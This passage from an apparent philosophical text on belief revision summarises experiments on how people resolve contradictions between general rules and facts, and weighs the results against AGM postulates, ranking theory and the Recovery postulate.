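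Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, studied which beliefs people give up when a general rule and a fact together contradict new information. For example, someone might believe that worried people find it hard to concentrate and that a certain person is worried, then learn that this person concentrates easily. The researchers ran three experiments on the recruitment platform Prolific, with 62, 60 and 60 participants.

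In the first experiment, people explained the contradiction in their own words, and 83% of the classifiable explanations changed or rejected a rule instead of a fact. In the second, people received an explanation from a trustworthy source, for instance that some worried people have good ways of coping, and then said what they would keep, discard or alter. Of their revisions, 86% were of the broader kind. The third experiment replaced each general rule with four statements about particular cases. In 67% of the revisions, people changed more beliefs than consistency required. One change was enough in the two simpler types of problem, but people made 2.14 on average in the simplest and 2.87 in the next. Two changes were enough in the hardest type, and people made 3.81 on average.

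Vasileiou and colleagues call such revisions non-minimal, but none of them violates an AGM postulate, because the postulates don't require people to give up as few beliefs as possible. In the first two experiments, as the paper points out, giving up the rule restores consistency just as well as giving up the fact. The preference for giving up the rule goes against Gärdenfors's idea that people should give up single facts before laws, but a rule of thumb about worried people is not a law of nature. In the third experiment, people had also accepted an explanation, and "some people cope well" is a reason to doubt all four statements, not just the one that the news contradicts. Ranking theory allows people to give up several statements even without the explanation, and without violating any postulate. If a single mistake about worry would make several of the statements false, news that contradicts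 one of them can remove the others too, as a wrong forecast could remove Sophia's belief about the bakery.

None of these studies tests Recovery, and a direct test would be hard to design. Participants would have to stop believing that George is a criminal and then accept it again. If the experimenter gets them to stop by telling them that the evidence against him was bad, they have learned something about the evidence, and their later answers will partly reflect that. If the experimenter simply tells them to suspend the belief, they must decide whether they should also, separately, give up the belief in the murder, and Hansson and Spohn disagree about that decision.
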